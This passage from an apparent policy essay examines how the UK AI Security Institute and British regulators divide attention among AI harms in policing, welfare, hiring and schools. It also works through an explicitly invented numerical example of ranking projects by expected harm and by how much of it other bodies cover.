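University researchers have done some of the basic work on AI in policing. In June 2026 they launched a public map of 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, according to Responsible AI UK's *PROBabLE Futures*. They concluded that adoption was outpacing governance, and that the person who was supposed to check a tool's output too often did so in name only. The AI Security Institute works with the Home Office on criminals who use AI, but it has published nothing mainly about police software that points to the wrong suspect.

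Welfare offers a better-documented example of harm. The Department for Work and Pensions uses software to pick out benefit claims that might be fraudulent. In 2024, a freedom of information request revealed that the department's own analysis had found the software wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others.

In housing, private landlords can use software to score prospective tenants. Equality and data protection law apply to these landlords, but applicants who never hear back about a flat are unlikely to suspect that software scored them, let alone complain.

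### Whether regulators can cover the rest

Gaps in the institute's output would matter little if regulators were filling them. In February 2024 the government gave British regulators £10 million to build their knowledge of AI, about a sixth of what the institute spends in a year. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended more funding for regulators' AI skills and described some of the needs as urgent.

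The law firm Bird & Bird found that regulators' work on AI varied widely. The competition authority had been particularly active, while the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator had concentrated on guidance and discussion. Neither the FCA nor the energy regulator, Ofgem, had taken any enforcement action over AI. Other regulators had fewer resources and less technical expertise. The firm also noted that the 2023 white paper had envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, but the 2025 action plan encouraged them to promote innovation.

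A regulator may be capable even if it has taken little enforcement action. The FCA has chosen to let firms try out AI systems under its supervision, which may catch faults before they affect customers. The MHRA runs a similar scheme for medical AI. But these schemes cover only firms that volunteer.

Even a regulator with plenty of staff cannot act on a case outside its legal powers. Since December 2023 the competition authority has investigated five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. It concluded that it had no jurisdiction to go further in four of them.

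The best evidence that regulators can fill a gap comes from hiring, the subject the institute dropped. The data protection regulator audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter candidates by legally protected characteristics. Others guessed people's sex or ethnicity without a lawful basis, or collected millions of profiles from job sites without the users' knowledge. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted them all. The audits were voluntary, so the worst suppliers may not have taken part.

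The Ada Lovelace Institute has raised doubts about regulators' capacity since before the AI Security Institute opened. An earlier study raised concerns about gaps in coverage and resources, according to GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute said the AI Security Institute had world-class technical capacity but was disconnected from regulatory action, MLex reported.

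The Ada Lovelace Institute's May 2026 report, *Measuring Up*, criticises how governments judge the success of AI governance. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, describes the main complaint: governments check whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment, but seldom find out whether anyone is safer as a result. The researchers found little evidence on whether AI governance was achieving its aims. They wanted regulators to agree on what counts as success, share methods for measuring it, and support independent audits.

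The same objection applies to counting blog posts and the 300 recommendations. A company can accept a recommendation and carry it out badly. A better measure would be whether the audited tools still treated similar candidates differently a year later.

### How public bodies choose between risks

Regulators have faced this kind of choice for decades, and many use risk-based regulation. The regulator decides which outcomes it most wants to prevent, scores each firm on how likely it is to cause them and how much harm would result, and sends inspectors to the firms with the highest scores. A food inspector therefore visits a meat plant more often than a shop that sells sealed biscuits.

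In 2010, the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin described weaknesses in the risk-scoring systems they had studied in practice. Scores depend on what the regulator already knows, so familiar dangers tend to get more attention than new ones. Scoring firms one at a time can also miss a danger that is small at each firm but large in total, such as one biased model used by forty lenders. In later work on low-risk activities, they discussed cheap ways to monitor them, including random inspections and occasional themed campaigns. An AI institute could do something similar by reserving a tenth of its tests for subjects outside its usual list. If those tests kept finding nothing, the staff would have better grounds for their priorities.

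A scoring formula can also hide the political choice of which risks to tolerate. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers made a similar point when they called measurement "inherently political".

In 2012, the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi wrote about how legislators often divide responsibility for one problem between agencies. They thought coordinating the agencies was often better than merging them, and described several tools for doing so, including a duty to consult, written agreements, jointly written rules and supervision by the president's office. In one of their examples, NHTSA was responsible for cars' fuel economy and the Environmental Protection Agency for their exhaust emissions. Because burning less fuel also reduces emissions, the two agencies wrote their standards together.

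When agencies' work overlaps, one may catch what another misses, but each also has a reason to leave the hard work to the other, a problem that the political scientist Michael Ting modelled in 2003. Freeman and Rossi wrote mainly about agencies with their own legal powers. Coordination between the British institute and a regulator is harder to arrange, because the institute has no rules to enforce and the regulator usually has no access to the model.

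### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an institute can take on two projects next year and has five to choose from. Its staff estimate the harm each problem would cause if nobody acted, in points that might each stand for £1 million of damage. They estimate the chance that a project would lead to a fix. They also estimate the share of the harm that other bodies will prevent anyway. The score is:

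harm × chance of a fix × (1 − share covered by others)

| Problem | Harm | Chance of a fix | Covered by others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with hacking | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 180 |
| AI help with making a pathogen | 800 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 160 |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 300 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 108 |
| AI tutors that weaken learning | 400 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 56 |
| Bias in hiring software | 500 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 |

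The institute chooses hacking and pathogens and ranks hiring last. Staff put regulators' coverage of hiring at 0.8 because equality and data protection law apply to about 80% of the harm. But regulators have enough people to examine only half of that harm, and without access to the models they find the cause in only half of what they examine. Real coverage is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, which gives hiring a score of 200 and moves it to the top.

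The institute's two projects can be expected to prevent 340 points of harm, slightly less than the 380 that projects on hacking and hiring would have prevented. The larger problem is that ministers believe only 100 points of harm from hiring software remain, when the true figure is 400. Nobody is looking for the other 300 because officially someone is already dealing with them.

The staff could have avoided the mistake without knowing the exact figure, because hiring ranks above pathogens whenever others cover less than 36% of the harm. They could probably have settled the question by phoning the regulators to ask how many cases they examined last year and in how many they found the cause.

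In the example, the institute could also help the regulators by giving them a test that lets them find the cause in every case they examine. The test would double coverage to 0.4 and prevent another 100 points of harm. If writing it takes a tenth of the effort of a full project, it is by far the best use of the institute's time.

The regulators can make the opposite mistake by assuming the institute has already tested the models and halving their own checks. Coverage then drops to 0.1, and 50 more points of harm go unprevented.

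In practice the estimates would be much rougher. The British institute's published criteria do not require staff to estimate how much harm a regulator prevents. A single score also does not reflect who is harmed, and many people would consider a harm worse if it fell mainly on those with the least money to recover from it.

### When unequal attention is right

Dividing the institute's time equally among sectors would be a bad rule. With ten sectors, it would have about ten technical staff for each, too few to run the hacking tests that the Bank of England relied on. A centre with $10 million has even more reason to cover only a few sectors.

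Harms also differ greatly in size. If AI added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, far more than from most faulty products. But nobody can measure such a chance well. If it were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and a careful person might prefer to study hospital software. The case for concentrating on catastrophes is strong, but it depends on estimates that vary by large factors among experts.

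Security work can also protect people in sectors the institute never mentions. In November 2026 a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, WSOC-TV reported. For someone waiting for a benefit payment, research on hacking may matter more than a study of AI in welfare offices. But it would not help a claimant whom the department's fraud software had wrongly flagged.

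Other bodies are sometimes better placed than the safety institute. The data protection regulator could examine hiring tools already in use, and the AI Economics Institute has the economists to study jobs. The FCA has legal powers over every lender it authorises and more than ten times the safety institute's budget. If the FCA fails to deal with biased loan decisions, the remedy is to press it to do so.

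That defence is weakest for schools. The institute reported that AI tools were undermining learning, but has since published nothing mainly about the problem. Inspectors visit schools, but no regulator has to approve a tutoring app before a school buys it. The harm may be small enough to leave alone, but somebody would have to measure it first.
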